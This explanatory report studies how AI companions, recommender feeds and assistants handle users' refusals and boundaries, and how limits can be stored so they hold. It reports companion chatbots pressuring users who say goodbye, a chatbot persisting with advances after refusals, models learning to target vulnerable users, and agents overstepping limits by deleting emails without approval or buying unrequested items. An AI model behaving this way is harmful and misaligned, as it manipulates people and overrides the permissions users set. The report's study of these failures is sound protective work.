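The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. They argue that a few real people rewarding the wrong behavior would be enough to cause the problem, which seems plausible for drink suggestions and late-night shopping. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems. The experiment shows that ordinary ratings can teach a model to single out vulnerable users, but it can't be used to estimate how often commercial training does so.

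### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best measurements of pressure in deployed products concern people who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The share of conversations with a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three sets of real chats, and was higher among longer conversations.

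They then tested six companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and sent a goodbye the researchers had written. Two people judged whether the companion's reply manipulated the user, for example by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing physically holding them back.

| App | Goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
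|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, or 374 of 1,000 replies. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the figure is 31%. The researchers included Flourish as a contrast because it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and they expected it to behave differently. Unlike the other five, it sold no premium extras at the time. Its clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them, but with only one such app, we can't tell whether its purpose, business model or instructions made the difference.

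De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people in three online experiments with about 3,300 adults by their own count. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. When Jessie instead said she had one more thing to say before they left, people sent 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The difference in messages is the source of the claim that manipulation raises engagement up to 14 times. The other four tactics also raised engagement, but by less. A second experiment found that the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

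Curiosity and anger explained the increase in messages, but enjoyment did not explain it in any condition. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. When Jessie grabbed people by the arm, one asked whether she was threatening them. Chai's simplest label would have counted that question as a success for the reply that provoked it.

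Counting the users who leave may also fail to expose the most effective tactic. In the third experiment, people read a single exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100, but with the "one more thing" reply it was 43. These ratings are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that a builder who looks only for lost users will miss pressure that people don't resent.

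The audit does not show that training on engagement produced the manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. In three of the apps, they picked popular characters at random, so clingy personas may explain some of the results. Chai, whose engagement training is the best documented of the six, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps. This is some evidence against a simple link between engagement training and clinginess, although Chai's training may have changed in the two years between its paper and the audit.

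A goodbye is also much weaker than a stated boundary. It announces what someone intends to do in the next minute, and they can freely change their mind. The participants in the main experiment had not even chosen to leave, because the instructions told them to send a goodbye and then let them chat for as long as they liked. The results show that pressing people when they refuse can increase what companies measure, but they do not show how often an app breaks a limit that a user meant to last.

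### Complaints from Replika users

Reviews of Replika, a companion app, provide evidence closer to the case of standing limits. Researchers who searched 35,105 negative reviews on Google Play found 800 that described sexual harassment by the chatbot. Reviewers complained that it made uninvited advances, persisted after they refused, and ignored their boundaries. People who had wanted a platonic or therapeutic companion were especially upset.

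The 800 cases are 2.3% of the negative reviews, but that percentage is a poor guide to how many users had the experience. Most users never write a review, and the sample excluded positive reviews. Some people who were harassed may have been too embarrassed to post or deleted the app without comment. Dividing by the total number of users wouldn't help either, because nobody knows how many had the same experience and didn't report it.

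Reviews can't establish the cause either. A reviewer sees what the chatbot wrote, but not its training data, its instructions, or whether the user's refusal was still in its context when it wrote the next message. The model may have learned to flirt from the votes of other users who liked it, or from its original training text. The company may also have promoted romance for commercial reasons.

The first explanation is possible, because Replika did train on votes. In *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), a set of slides, the Replika engineer Fedorenko says the team was trying to raise the share of upvotes. The team trained its own model on replies that users had upvoted. The app generated ten candidate replies for each request, but Fedorenko does not say how it chose among them. In an undated blog post, Replika says that it plans a tool for ranking answers by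 human feedback and that it had already used a version of that approach. Replika also admits in the post that votes can make the model favour likability over accuracy and agree too readily. None of this links a particular advance to other users' upvotes.

Replika's buttons would have made the problem hard to detect in any case. Its help page lists six reactions to a message: upvote, downvote, love, offensive, funny and meaningless. A user whose companion returns to a subject they have refused can downvote the message, but people also downvote messages that make no sense. They can mark it as offensive, but a repeated invitation to a wine tasting, for example, isn't offensive even if the user has already declined. An "I already said no to this" button would give the developer a specific label for ignored refusals.

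### Checks on the feedback data

A builder can begin by filling in this section's first table for their own product, recording for each training signal what label a reply gets if the user objects, changes the subject, leaves for the day or never returns. If a reply gets a positive label when the user objects, the reward model learns to favor replies that provoke objections.

They should also find out how much of the conversation the reward model takes as input. Chai's reward model worked best with the last 256 tokens, which is under 200 words, and Meta's took up to ten turns. A limit the user stated three weeks ago lies outside both windows. Unless the software adds the limit to the input, the reward model cannot lower a reply's score for breaking it.

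The most direct check compares rewards with and without a refusal. The builder takes a conversation in which the user has refused something and writes two next replies, one that raises it again and one that offers something else. The replies should match in length and warmth, because a model like Meta's may otherwise just reward the more cheerful one. The builder scores both replies with the refusal in the conversation, then again with it removed. Each time, the builder subtracts the score of the reply that offers something else from the score of the reply that raises the refused thing again.

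Suppose the gap is +0.8 without the refusal and +0.5 with it. The refusal has reduced the reward model's preference for the wine tasting, but the gap is still positive, so training will still favour the tasting. By the formula from the previous section, a language model that started at even odds and was trained with β at 5 would suggest the tasting 92% of the time after the user had said no. The gap has to be negative once the user refuses, and it should stay negative when the refusal is polite or softened with a joke. Averages can mislead here too, so the builder should count the conversations with a positive gap and read them.

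The builder can run a rougher version of the same test on logged conversations by taking replies that followed a user's refusal and comparing the average label of those that returned to the subject with the average label of those that did not. It is rougher because an assistant may have returned to the subject mainly with users who seemed open to it.

Finding the missing users requires a list of everyone who stated a limit, rather than everyone who left a rating. For each user, the list should record whether the assistant later broke the limit, whether the user reacted, and whether they were still active a month later. Users whose limits the assistant broke may differ in other ways from those whose limits it kept. An A/B test avoids this problem if the builder looks only at users who had stated a limit before the test began, because each of them was assigned a version at random.

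Such a test needs more people than companies may expect. To detect a drop from 50% to 45% in the share of users who return each month, each version needs roughly 1,600 users who have stated a limit. If one user in a hundred has stated a limit, each version needs 160,000 users in total. Chai's retention tests used groups of at least 10,000. At the same rate, a group of 10,000 would include about 100 users with stated limits, too few to detect anything but a very large drop.

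To test whether user feedback is responsible for pressure on users, a builder can train several versions with different weights on that feedback, as Meta did. The builder then counts how often each version returns to a subject the user has refused to discuss and checks whether the count rises with the weight. Counting matters because reading samples can miss the start of a trend. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in their middle version, although its rate of "bye" had already nearly tripled.

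To catch targeting like that produced by Williams and colleagues, someone has to inspect replies to the kinds of users who appeared in training, especially those whose notes mention recovery, debt or illness. General benchmarks contain no such notes. Outside testers usually can't make this check because they lack the training conversations.

These checks only help if a bad result can stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. A builder can set a similar rule in advance, such as no release while the reward gap after a refusal is positive in more than a set share of test conversations. The obvious fix is to assign a label of 0 to every reply that broke a limit, whatever the user did next. The builder should then rerun the checks and include softer forms of pressure among the test replies, since a model no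 longer rewarded for suggesting the wine tasting may still be rewarded for asking whether the user is quite sure.

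## What happens after a user presses "not interested"

Video feeds and advertising systems have offered buttons for refusing content for years, so they provide the longest record of whether refusals last. A button is cruder than a sentence typed to an assistant because the user can't explain how much the refusal covers or how long it should last. But in both cases, the user has refused something that their own history and the tastes of similar users suggest they would like.

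### A test with copied accounts

The most direct test used TikTok's For You page, the stream of videos the app picks for each user. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts that followed fixed rules. They copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts and confirmed that the copies then received about as many videos on the chosen topic as the original. Because the copies share a history, any lasting difference between their feeds must come from what they do next or from chance.

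Each run covered one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) in three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then watched every on-topic video in its feed and skipped the rest. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5% of the feed over this phase, and fitness 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

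In the second phase, some copies of that account rejected the topic by skipping every video, and others by watching each on-topic video and then marking it "Not interested". In an initial test with cooking, on-topic videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching, 16% for copies that skipped and 4.75% for copies that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. The button therefore outweighed both the account's history and its continued watching of cooking videos.

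The full experiment had five runs per topic. In ten of the fifteen runs, the button reduced on-topic videos significantly more than skipping did, and in the other five, skipping worked about as well.

In the third phase, some accounts resumed watching videos on the topic, while their twins kept refusing them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that resumed watching received significantly more on-topic videos than its twin.

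| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| All topics | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

The explicit refusal held up better than the implicit one, but it still failed in a third of the runs. Five runs per topic are too few to show that sports betting is less likely to return than cooking.

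The runs without a relapse are also less reassuring than they seem, because the test required a difference at the 99% confidence level. If the twin account that kept refusing received 10 betting videos out of 200, the other account had to receive about 25 to count as a relapse, and anything below that would have counted as a success for the button.

The accounts behaved more simply than people do. They followed one topic, never replaced it with a new interest, and never liked, shared or commented. A language model identified each video's topic from its text. In a check against human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking were probably somewhat higher. Kaplan and colleagues also accept that a statistically significant reduction can still be smaller than a user expected.

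### Whether a relapse is an override

Every account that relapsed had started watching the topic again. TikTok may have overridden a refusal that still applied, or it may have responded reasonably to a change in taste. The experiment can't show which, because the accounts had no intentions and the button doesn't record what users intend.

People press "not interested" for different reasons. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that it was the most common form of explicit feedback among its interviewees, 21 of whom mentioned it. They used it to avoid similar posts, and several also valued it as a way to get a more varied feed. If someone was tired of pasta videos but later watches a few, the system can reasonably recommend pasta again. But someone who refused betting videos because they had lost money gambling may have been trying to stop themselves watching them, so watching a few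 again doesn't show that they have withdrawn the limit.

The feed also helps create the viewing that counts as evidence against the refusal. At 4.75%, a session of 200 videos still contains nine or ten on the refused topic, and watching them can bring more. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) showed how far such reactions can push a feed. Its software learned by trial and error which actions drew TikTok toward a topic, and obtained twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account. If TikTok had removed betting videos altogether, the accounts in the third phase would have had none to relapse on, and a user who had really changed their mind could still have searched for them.

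A few more copied accounts would reduce the ambiguity. One could refuse a topic and then skip everything. If the topic came back anyway, renewed interest could not explain it. Another could watch a single betting video after the refusal, to test whether that is enough to bring the topic back. A third could repeat the same viewing without having refused the topic, which would show whether the refusal still had any effect once watching resumed.

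### What people say and what they watch

Researchers describe this as a conflict between stated preferences, which people express in words, and revealed preferences, which others infer from their behaviour. The case for using behaviour is partly practical. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *CTRL-Rec* that users put only a small part of what they want into words, so a system has to infer the rest. Some people interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had switched off personalization but eventually switched it back on because their feed became much less relevant.

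The case against relying on behaviour is that people often watch things they don't want more of, and want things they have never clicked on. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who would like to see thoughtful history videos but doesn't usually watch them. They also cite research suggesting that systems built to maximize engagement amplify divisive posts that users would rather not see.

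*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that infers a user's interests from their activity and lists some of them in plain language for the user to correct. When 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests, they accepted about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and another 29% were interests they no longer had.

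The opposite mismatch appeared when users asked for a topic. They liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched their requests, compared with 9.90% of the others, yet they watched the requested videos for 10% less time and skipped slightly more of them within three seconds. A system trained only on watch time could learn to show people less of what they asked for. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways, such as quality.

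Both kinds of evidence help estimate how much a user would value a video. For an ordinary preference, it makes sense to combine them and give more weight to whichever predicts better. But a user who sets a boundary isn't predicting what they will watch, so watching a video they asked not to see doesn't prove the boundary wrong.

### Two YouTube studies that seem to disagree

YouTube has been studied for longer, and two studies within a year reached very different conclusions about the same button. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing it sent YouTube either one of four existing signals or nothing, depending on the group to which the software had randomly assigned the person. Research assistants then judged whether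 later recommendations were too similar to the video the person had rejected.

Mozilla reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these bad recommendations compared with the button that did nothing. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One volunteer's watch history included a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. In the three months after the volunteer removed it, YouTube recommended dozens of videos in the same style, including the original.

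These percentages describe relative changes in something fairly rare. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter with the main results, estimates that when YouTube received no signal, about 2.3% of recommendations were bad, meaning that they closely resembled a given rejected video. That is four or five in every 200. If the reported reductions applied evenly, about four would remain after using "Not interested", and between two and three after using the most effective control.

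YouTube objected to how Mozilla judged its controls. A spokeswoman said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. This is a fair objection to part of the study, since someone who blocks one cooking channel may still want other cooking videos. Mozilla concedes in *Quantitative study*, an account of its methods, that one press need not suppress a whole topic forever.

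The objection doesn't apply to everything Mozilla found. After people pressed "Don't recommend channel", about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the channel they had refused, compared with 0.4% in the group whose button did nothing. Some people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case. The worry about echo chambers is also more about political viewpoints than horror clips or war footage, which were among the things people rejected.

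Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used simulated users in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022, each one watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then made 40 attempts to remove that topic from its recommendations, all with the same method. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other method. No method had a significant effect on the recommendations YouTube shows beside a video while it plays.

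| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who refused | 6,147 volunteers who rejected at least one video | 139 simulated users, about 20 per method |
| How often | About 5 rejections each, of any video | Up to 40 attempts each, on one topic |
| What counted as a failure | A later video too similar to a rejected one | Any video from a channel on the topic |
| Reduction from "Not interested" | 11% | 88% on the homepage |
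| Reduction from "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% on the homepage |

Much of the gap probably comes from repetition. A single "Not interested" could refer to the subject, the presenter or the thumbnail, so it gives YouTube little reason to remove a topic. Forty presses on videos with nothing else in common make the topic clear. "Don't recommend channel" identifies the channel with one press, which may be why its results differ so little between the studies. In Liu and colleagues' test, it removed almost everything from the refused channels, and nearly all the remaining on-topic videos came from channels the account had not yet refused.

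The simulated users also did nothing that conflicted with their refusals while they were making them, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube for months and may have kept watching similar videos. Mozilla counted recommendations beside videos as well as on the homepage, and in its study, too, the controls worked less well beside videos. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the current video affects those recommendations more than anything the user did earlier.

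Mozilla's figure is closer to what an ordinary user gets from a few presses, and the other shows what a determined user can achieve on the homepage within a few hours, so neither is the button's true effectiveness. The simulated accounts ran for less than six hours on average, too short to show whether the topic came back later. Mozilla found that the effect of the controls changed little over time, although similar videos became less common in every group, possibly because YouTube's estimates of people's interests fade.

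An assistant has to respect a user's first refusal and apply it to similar suggestions. A person in recovery shouldn't have to reject forty bars before the assistant stops recommending places to drink.

### Advertisements that users asked to see less of

Advertising gives a clearer example of other people's data outweighing a refusal. In *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 Facebook users and asked a randomly chosen half to mark "See less" for ads about either parenting or weight control. In three rounds about a week apart, participants shared the ads they saw. Marking "See less" did not significantly reduce the number of ads on the topic.

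The control was also less effective for some users whose age and gender matched the topic, such as women aged 25 to 45 when the topic was parenting. These users resemble the people who respond to such ads, so a system that learns from similar users is more likely to keep showing them the ads.

Castleman and Korolova suggest that the control acts on interest categories, which now matter less in ad targeting. Facebook's help page promised that advertisers could no longer target a user by an interest the user had asked to see less of. But Meta's newer Advantage+ tools can choose an audience from people's browsing, past purchases and similarity to other users, without using interest categories. A refusal attached to an interest category may therefore never reach the model that now picks the audience. This is a hypothesis, since outsiders can't see how Meta delivers ads.

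The study could have missed a modest effect because only 28 people marked "See less" for weight control and 46 for parenting. Many participants had seen no ads on their topic at the start, so the researchers asked them to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which gave Facebook new signs of interest. As in the TikTok audit, participants' behaviour then conflicted with their refusal. Castleman and Korolova argue that such visits shouldn't weaken the control, and they are right for a user with a firm limit.

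In a 2022 study by Gak, Olojo and Salehi, cited by Castleman and Korolova, targeted advertising worsened anxiety about food and exercise and harmed self-esteem among people with histories of disordered eating. Someone with that history may look up calorie counts during a bad week, and any system that learns from browsing would count those searches as interest. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2021 case study in which Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, concluded that Facebook gave users no real control over disturbing ads. A case study can show that controls fail some users, but it can't establish how often they fail.

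### Giving a refusal precedence over behaviour

Newer controls let people write what they want, which removes some of the guesswork about meaning. They differ in what the software does with a refusal after reading it. CTRL-Rec adds the user's request to the ordinary ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × match with the request

The weight w sets how much the request counts. Carroll and colleagues say this approach could handle requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". Suppose w is 0.5, a war film has an engagement score of 0.9 and a request match of 0, and a comedy has 0.3 and 1. The war film scores 0.9 and the comedy 0.8, so the war film ranks first even though the user asked never to see one. Only a weight larger than the range of engagement scores would reliably keep it below every permitted film. Platforms usually choose such weights through A/B tests, and a test that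 rewards engagement would favour a smaller weight.

In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined each film's position in two rankings instead of its raw scores, which leaves the same trade-off. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the method significantly improved users' satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. That is a good result for ordinary requests, but filtering out items below a threshold, which the paper mentions in passing, is a better option for refusals.

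*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses such a filter. The system turns typed or spoken requests into a lasting profile, and a language model gives each candidate post a positive score if it fits the profile and a negative one if it matches something the user has refused. The system deletes posts below a threshold before it combines the remaining scores with predicted engagement, so a deleted post can't return because it is popular. The model scored posts with 98.85% accuracy in offline tests, but overall accuracy doesn't show how often it lets a refused post through. The profile could also lose a refusal, because a language model rewrites it after new requests and removes records that appear to contradict each other. If a user who has refused betting videos later asks for more football, the model could misread the two requests as a conflict and remove the refusal.

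CLEAR avoids that risk by storing what users explicitly add or remove separately from what the model infers. A removal stays in force until the user changes it, whatever the model infers later. Users' explicit choices should take precedence in this way, but recording them correctly isn't enough. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, the standard filter removed videos by category label, but refused interests still reappeared in people's recommendations. When they also pushed down ordinary recommendations that resembled a refused interest, the share of refused interests that reappeared fell by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after a week, 15.3% after two weeks and 24.0% after four.

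Those are relative reductions, so they don't show how often a refusal failed. A 24% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 38%, or from 5% to 3.8%. The paper does give an absolute rate for requests to see more of something. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. A developer should measure refusals the same way, as the share of refused topics that came back within a day, a week and a month.

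*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a filter's strictness from earlier feedback so that the expected share of unwanted recommendations stays below a chosen level. It can be added to any recommender, but the remaining recommendations will be somewhat fewer or less useful. The method is better suited to feeds where occasional mistakes are tolerable than to enforcing a user's boundaries, because a 5% limit still allows ten unwanted videos in 200, and a guarantee about the average doesn't protect each user.

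### Scope, decay and visibility

YouTube and Mozilla disagreed largely because the buttons didn't specify whether they covered a video, a channel or a topic. A written refusal can be more precise, but people don't think of every case when they write one. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu et al., 2026), people designed custom feeds for the social network Bluesky, either by describing them unaided or through an interview that helped them notice gaps and edge cases. Participants significantly preferred the feeds from the interviews. An assistant could similarly ask one or two questions when a user first sets a limit, such as whether "no bars" includes restaurants known for their wine.

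It makes sense for a system to forget an interest that the user hasn't shown for months, and CLEAR lets inferred interests expire this way, but the same rule is harmful for refusals. If a system respects a limit perfectly, the user sees nothing to object to and sends no further refusals. Software that gives recent signals more weight will then treat the limit as old and weakly supported, so the limit could fade because the system respected it. Some refusals are temporary, but the user should set the end date rather than have the system infer it from their silence.

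Users also need to find the control and see what it did. TikTok puts "Not interested" behind a long press or inside the sharing menu. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of American adults who use YouTube didn't know about its "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it had used it against unwanted recommendations. Mozilla found that people who could refuse a video with one click gave about twice as much feedback as people who had only YouTube's own menus. The difference was statistically significant once Mozilla left out the heaviest users.

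If a refusal fails and the user can't see a record of it, they can't tell whether the system lost it, applied it narrowly or ignored it. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had to guess, and one suspected that the platform was showing slightly less of the unwanted content to see whether they noticed. People also couldn't learn from Facebook's ad explanations why ads on a topic they had refused kept appearing.

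*PILOT* (2025), a tool for building social media feeds, keeps a list of everything the user has asked for. Users can check how an entry affected the feed, edit, pause or remove it, or return the whole list to an earlier state. The equivalent for an assistant is a page that shows "never suggest bars or drinks" in the user's own words, how the software interprets it, and any recent suggestion it blocked. If a cocktail bar still turns up in an itinerary, the user can see whether the limit is missing from the list or is still there but didn't work.

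## Recording a boundary and deciding what may be inferred

Software must store a limit before it can show or enforce it. When the user in recovery types "never suggest bars or drinks", the software has to recognise the sentence as a limit, determine what it covers, choose whether to forbid such suggestions or ask first, set how long the limit lasts, and confirm the result with the user. Every step involves some guesswork, much of it based on data from other people.

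### Recognising a limit

*InferPriv* (2026), a paper on privacy leaks in AI assistants, includes a prompt for extracting hard constraints from a user's stored statements. A statement qualifies only if it is explicit, rules out some plans that someone might otherwise make for the user, and lets a checker judge objectively whether a plan complies. "Never suggest bars or drinks" qualifies. "Keep the trip wholesome" doesn't, because nobody can check it objectively. "I'm six months sober" doesn't either, because it states a fact rather than a rule, and the prompt forbids inferring restrictions from medical conditions.

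This standard is sensible for a rule that will bind the assistant for months, but the software shouldn't ignore statements that fall just short of it. If a user mentions being six months sober while planning a trip, the assistant can ask once whether to leave alcohol out of the plans.

A limit is also separate from the task it accompanies. For example, the user wants a plan for Singapore whether or not it may include bars. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for a user's requirement about how to carry out a task. The requirement applies to later relevant requests until the user changes it or its scope ends.

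This makes limits easy to lose. When a conversation grows too long for a model, many systems replace it with a summary designed to keep the task going. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the summaries kept only 17% of users' limits on average. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before the software summarized the conversation. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

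Users can't do much about this by wording their limits carefully. With one summarizing system, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of limits kept from 9% to 22%. Wang and colleagues kept 90–95% by having a small language model read only the user's messages and copy any limits into a list outside the summary. The tests used 15 hand-written limits, and the 90–95% figure doesn't count ordinary remarks that the model mistook for limits. Even so, the difference is large enough that a developer should store limits separately from the summary.

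### Fixing what the limit covers

*AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning agents, observes that people usually object to an attribute of a thing, such as being noisy or sharp, or to a way of using it, and seldom to the thing itself. The user in recovery wants to avoid alcohol. If the software records only the category "bar", it will allow a brewery tour and a champagne cruise, and it may block an alcohol-free bar or even a sushi bar.

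Recording the attribute solves this but can be too broad. A rule against any place that serves alcohol would exclude many hotels and restaurants in Singapore, so the assistant has to ask whether the user wants that.

The software also has to record which acts the limit covers. The user said "suggest", which plainly includes putting a bar in an itinerary. It should also include asking whether they fancy a drink, since asking is a way of suggesting one.

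### Forbidding or asking first

*U-Define* (2026), a study of how people give rules to AI planners, notes that users struggle to decide how strict a rule should be. Many permission systems offer a middle setting, "ask me first", but this is not a safe compromise for the user in recovery, because the question would itself be a suggestion.

The study of user-written rules mentioned earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows what happens when people rely on this setting. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the agent attempted. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

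One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
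| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants who wrote rules answered fewer questions, but they did not reliably save time once the minutes spent writing rules were included. They felt as much in control as the other participants.

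The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that the "ask" rules referred to them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved most of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

A person who writes "ask" wants to be consulted, but they decide later, when the agent presents a specific and plausible action, and they may change their mind at that point. Before the simulated day began, participants said what they wanted in eight similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked about a matching overreach action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have had good reasons, but the study can't show why they changed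 their minds.

The "never" rules did decide cases in advance. They stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the tasks required, because a category like "delete something" includes both an old work record and an obvious duplicate. Broad categories don't fully explain why people avoided "never", however. Every attempt to read private data was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions there, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, so it was reasonable to leave the decision until later.

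The comparison has weaknesses. No real money or data was at stake. The study recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, although the result was similar in the original randomized sample. The 66.8% approval rate excludes actions that the most cautious participants had already forbidden, so it exaggerates how much more willing the rule writers were to approve actions.

If a user says "never", the software should store a prohibition and not soften it to "ask". If a user chooses "ask", the software should first show them a few examples of what the assistant would ask about.

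### Setting the duration and confirming the record

Users often state how long a rule should last. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models follow rules over many turns. Some of its wordings bind the model "for the duration of this chat", and others cancel all earlier rules and apply a new one "from now on". "No bars tonight" should expire by morning, and "I'm off alcohol this month" should expire when the month ends. A limit stated with "never" should last until the user changes it.

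If the user's wording doesn't make clear how long a boundary lasts, the assistant should ask. Dropping the boundary too soon exposes the user to what they ruled out, while keeping it too long removes options, which the user may not notice because they never see what the assistant left out.

Users also need to see how the software has interpreted their statements. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, describes a user writing "I prefer work life balance", after which the app displayed a notice that it had updated its memory and stored "User prefers work-life balance". This is adequate for a preference, but a limit needs a confirmation that states its scope and duration. In the running example, the assistant could reply, "I won't suggest bars, alcoholic drinks or outings built around alcohol, such as brewery tours, until you tell me otherwise. Are restaurants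 and hotels that also serve alcohol all right?" If the user says yes, the software can store the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's words | "never suggest bars or drinks" |
| Covers | Places where drinking is the main activity, alcoholic drinks, and outings built around alcohol |
| Does not cover | Restaurants and hotels that also serve alcohol, but the assistant should not recommend their bars or wine lists |
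| Acts | Suggesting, offering, asking whether the user wants one, and booking one without a request |
| Strictness | Forbid |
| Exception | A direct request from the user, for that request only |
| Duration | Until the user changes it |
| Source | The user's own message, with its date, and their reply to the confirmation |
| Reason | Not stored |

The limit should apply from the first message, even if the user never answers the question. The assistant should also confirm the limit in the conversation, because people may not look in the settings. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 15 people to deal with information they didn't want an assistant to remember. With conventional controls, only three found the memory page, while seven told the assistant to forget.

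### Keeping the reason out of memory

The record leaves out the user's reason because the assistant doesn't need it to follow the rule. Storing the reason may also keep something the user mentioned only in passing.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request. The entries also tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Similarly, "I had a rough night and wanted a drink" could become a permanent note about addiction. Zaman and Hoque identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some. They also collected the histories in February 2026, before ChatGPT's current memory system was introduced. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, OpenAI's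 help page said in January 2026 that the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information proactively.

To learn what people want an assistant to forget, Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 users and sorted them into 15 categories. Many of the categories, such as health, finances, sex and religion, are familiar from privacy law. Less familiar ones include emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and stigmatized activities. Context also matters, so a user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job. The survey accepted only people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how common such wishes are.

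The team then built FENCE, a prototype that lets users choose protected categories in advance. When a message falls into one of them, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory. Twelve of the 15 participants found its behaviour easier to understand than that of ordinary memory controls, and they also rated it as more usable and trustworthy. It did not significantly reduce mental effort. These were first impressions from an hour-long session. On a separate test set, the model that sorted messages for the prototype missed 18% of the labels that human reviewers had assigned, and 32% of the labels it assigned were wrong.

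Software that protects a whole conversation by keeping it out of memory also discards any boundary stated there. If a user who has protected health information types "I'm in recovery, so never suggest bars or drinks", the software would discard the limit along with the reason for it. Xu and colleagues point to a similar conflict for someone who wants health information forgotten but an allergy remembered. The software should therefore copy the limit into the boundary record before it applies the memory filter.

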